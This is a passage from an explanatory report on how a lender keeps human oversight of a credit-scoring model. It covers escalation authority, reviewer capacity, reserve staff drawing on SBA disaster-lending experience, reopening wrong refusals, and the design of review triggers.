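The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that a bank can use a retired model to challenge its replacement. A retired model can also take over decisions, but only if the lender has kept it running on current data and it can still produce specific reasons for refusal. Scoring each month's applications with both models would show whether the old one still works.

An old model would also misjudge the brokers' applicants, because it would rely on the same overstated incomes. The lender could instead use a simple rule for that channel, such as lending no more than $2,000 to anyone whose employer hasn't confirmed their income. Simple rules refuse more people who would have repaid, and they can create gaps between groups, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest's lending process. The lender should test its emergency rules for such gaps before it needs them.

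### Who may order a return to review

The model approves about 24 channel loans each working day, so it would approve about 240 more during a two-week wait for a committee. If the default rate has doubled to 6%, the wait would cost about $21,600.

The person who runs the monitoring should therefore be able to order a larger sample immediately. The head of credit risk should be able to require human approval of every decision in a segment, or halt the segment, without the agreement of the sales team that earns commission from it. Loosening control again should be harder and should require the agreement of an independent model validator.

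Under the UK principles, one senior manager takes overall responsibility for model risk. That manager's duties may include taking prompt remedial action and ensuring there are enough resources. Validators should also have access to the board so they can raise a concern if the manager resists. An executive who approves the savings from a step-down in human review should have to show how the lender would reverse the step-down.

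Whoever decides how to respond to a warning should record the evidence, the likely cause, the response and a date to review it. A decision to do nothing needs the same record. Otherwise the next analyst who sees late payments rise may not know that a colleague dismissed the same warning six months earlier.

### What two reviewers can do

Reading all 800 channel applications takes 267 hours a month. The two remaining reviewers have 140 hours each, or 280 in total, and they already spend 167 of those on the 5% sample. The two jobs together take 434 hours, which is slightly more than three people can do.

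If the reviewers keep up the sample, they have 113 hours left for the channel, enough for 340 files. That leaves 460 applicants waiting after one month and 1,380 after three. If they keep up the sample and still review all 800 files, they have about eight and a half minutes for each. If they drop the sample, they can finish the channel's files with 13 hours to spare, but nobody checks the other 9,200 applications, and one week of sick leave would put them behind.

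Two people should probably read only the 480 applications that the model would approve, since refused applicants can't miss payments. That takes 160 hours and leaves time to sample 360 files instead of 500. Two people could not handle a fault affecting 2,000 applications a month.

The main practical weakness of a step-down is that most of its savings come from employing fewer reviewers, and the lender needs those reviewers back when the model fails.

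### How quickly lenders can add staff

Some companies have tried to reverse staff cuts they made because of AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 and reversed the decision on August 21, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The same article cites a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half in which 44% of finance hiring managers said they had rehired for a position eliminated because of AI. Robert Half makes money from hiring, however, and Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, cautions that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. Commonwealth Bank also acted within weeks, whereas a lender whose reviewers left two years ago may find that they have other jobs or have forgotten much of the work.

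Better evidence comes from the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to households and firms after disasters. Its surges in work come from storms, not faulty models, but it too has to find people at short notice who can judge loan applications. After the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005, it had trouble training and supervising thousands of temporary staff, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Small Business Administration*. The SBA then planned to cross-train other employees and recruit a reserve.

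The SBA was still unprepared for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. GAO's *SBA Disaster Assistance* found that decisions on business loans took an average of 38 or 45 days, depending on the type of loan, against a goal of 21. The SBA had forecast the number of business applications well, but they came in sooner than it expected, largely because more people applied online. It had also misjudged how quickly its staff could process applications, so it was late in adding staff.

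US law requires the SBA to keep at least 800 permanent disaster staff and 1,000 reservists. When three hurricanes struck in 2017, its disaster staff grew from 758 in early August to 2,579 eight weeks later and 5,094 in mid-December, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Results of SBA's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020). The agency met its time goals for complete applications, but 24% of those from Hurricane Harvey were still pending at the end of October. It had also shortened or skipped training for volunteers and new hires. If the example lender expanded at the same rate, its two reviewers would become about seven after eight weeks and 13 after four months.

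The SBA processed applications faster after Hurricane Helene in 2024, taking 20 days on average, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Hurricane Helene* (2025). Changes other than staffing could explain some of that improvement.

### Reserves, rotation, drills and slower lending

The example lender could keep two spare reviewers for $11,200 a month, but they would have little to do in most months. It could instead train six employees from other departments. If each practised on 20 old applications a month, the practice would take 40 hours in total and cost $1,600. During an alarm, the six employees would provide 420 hours by spending half their time on reviews, more than the 267 needed for the channel.

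A reserve of reviewers can fail if its members are all busy at once. Debt collectors know a lot about why borrowers stop paying, but a recession that sets off the lender's alarms will also give them more of their usual work. The lender should therefore draw the reserve from several departments, including some that are quieter in a downturn, such as sales.

Rotating employees through review keeps them in practice on live applications. If six employees each spend two months a year in review, together they fill one full-time position, and the lender always has several people who have done the job recently. The disadvantage is that the reviewer on duty usually has less experience than a permanent one would.

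Drills show whether the plan would work, although they don't add staff. The lender could give its reservists one day's channel applications, about 40 files, without warning. If they took 35 minutes a file instead of 20, the channel would need 467 hours a month, or more than three people. The SBA similarly overestimated its staff's speed before Sandy. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, Galletti and Goldman suggest that boards use realistic exercises to find out whether their banks could run manual fallbacks at scale with their current staff and skills.

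The lender could avoid adding staff by capping the channel applications it accepts at 340 a month, which its two reviewers could read without giving up the sample. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework includes a similar control for AI agents, a limit on how fast they can act. A cap would mainly hurt the 460 applicants who have to wait or borrow elsewhere, so it is better as a stopgap for a few weeks than as a substitute for trained people. A lender of this size would do well to combine a small reserve with two drills a year, and use a cap until the reservists start.

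### When reviewers can't see the fault

Before paying for any of this, the lender should check that its reviewers can recognise the bad loans. It can mix the files of the 14 late borrowers with those of 28 channel borrowers who have paid on time, and ask reviewers to pick out the risky ones without seeing the payment records. This takes 14 hours. Review will probably help if they flag ten of the late borrowers and five of the others. Flagging five of the late borrowers and ten of the others would be no better than chance, because that is the same share of each group.

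Suppose the reviewers do no better than chance because the brokers' customers are borrowing from several lenders in the same week, and the other loans aren't yet on their credit reports. Reading every file would delay 800 people a month and prevent hardly any defaults. If the odds of repayment have halved at every score, the lender can raise the cutoff for brokers' customers from 600 to 620, since 20 points on its scale double the odds. That would bring the default risk of the lowest-scoring applicant it approves back to 4.8%.

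Human review is also the wrong remedy for inaccurate bureau scores, like those at Equifax, and for a variable that disadvantages one group. The lender has to fix these faults or stop using the scores or variable. It may still want a person to handle appeals in the meantime.

### Reopening past decisions

Improving future decisions does not help people the lender has already misjudged. A lender should reopen a past decision if correct data or a lawful rule would have changed the result, but it need not do so just because a prediction turned out wrong.

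The misread tax returns are a clear case for reopening decisions. If the fault lasted three months, the lender refused 1,800 self-employed applicants, 450 of them wrongly. It can find the 450 by correcting the incomes and running all 1,800 applications through the model again. If it waits for appeals and only 5% of the 450 appeal, it will correct about 23 decisions. Rescoring is possible only if the lender has kept each application's original data and the version of the model that scored it.

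The lender should then offer these applicants a new decision. Their circumstances may have changed, so it has to check that they can still afford the loan. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A $5,000 loan at five percentage points more costs up to $250 extra in a year, which the lender could reasonably reimburse. If it approved borrowers but overcharged them, it can work out the correct rate and refund the difference.

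In the broker channel, the people harmed are mostly borrowers with loans they can't afford. If a broker inflated their incomes without telling them, the lender should consider waiving fees and lowering payments, and shouldn't wait for all of them to fall behind. A borrower who lied on the form has a much weaker claim to this relief.

### Reducing review a second time

Suppose the lender reviews every application from the channel and also starts getting income figures directly from employers. Repayment results would take months to show whether the employer figures fixed the problem, so the lender should check the application files first. Reviewers can compare 300 applications with payslips in two weeks. If they find no overstated incomes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of overstated incomes.

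The lender could then have people review a random quarter of the channel and let the model decide the rest. The model would approve about 360 loans a month on its own, or 2,880 in eight months. About 14 of those borrowers would be late after three months if the repair had worked, and about 29 if it had not. If the lender requires 20 or fewer late borrowers before it cuts human review back to a 5% sample, a repaired process will pass 94% of the time and an unrepaired one about 6% of the time. The test takes 11 months, including the three-month wait after the last loans.

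Before it cuts human review a second time, the lender should also show in a drill that it could bring full review back. If the reserve reviewers who handled the first alarm have since left, the model's better results are not enough to justify the cut.

Human review can also go on too long. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to decide in advance when to reduce or remove manual adjustments to a model's output, and to set triggers for validation and repair if the adjustments continue. Similarly, if reviewers are still correcting the same fault after a year, the lender should rebuild the model or close the channel.

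### Whether automatic triggers cause needless swings

Some managers would object to fixed triggers because small random changes could push a lender into full review one month and out of it the next, so applicants with the same facts would get different treatment. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) moved away from an automatic response while writing its principles. In its draft, it said that firms "should impose restrictions" on a model once staff had escalated a problem. In the final text, it asked firms to consider restrictions, and it described the revised escalation section as less prescriptive.

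Leaving every response to judgment is also risky, because the managers who judge an alarm may benefit from the lending. The lender can avoid most needless swings in human review by making only the cheap responses automatic. Raising the channel's sample from 5% to 25% costs about $2,100 a month. Even three false alarms a year, each lasting a month, would cost $6,400, while a doubling of defaults costs $43,200 for each month it goes unchecked. Halting on a false alarm costs about $50,000 a month, so a person should normally decide whether to halt.

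For intermediate responses, such as having a person approve every decision in a segment, the lender could have the trigger take effect after two working days unless the head of credit risk cancels it and records why. The lender can also prevent rapid swings in the level of review by requiring more evidence to reduce review than to restore it, as factories do with inspection. For example, a lender using the 11-month test above could not return to its 5% sample after one good month.
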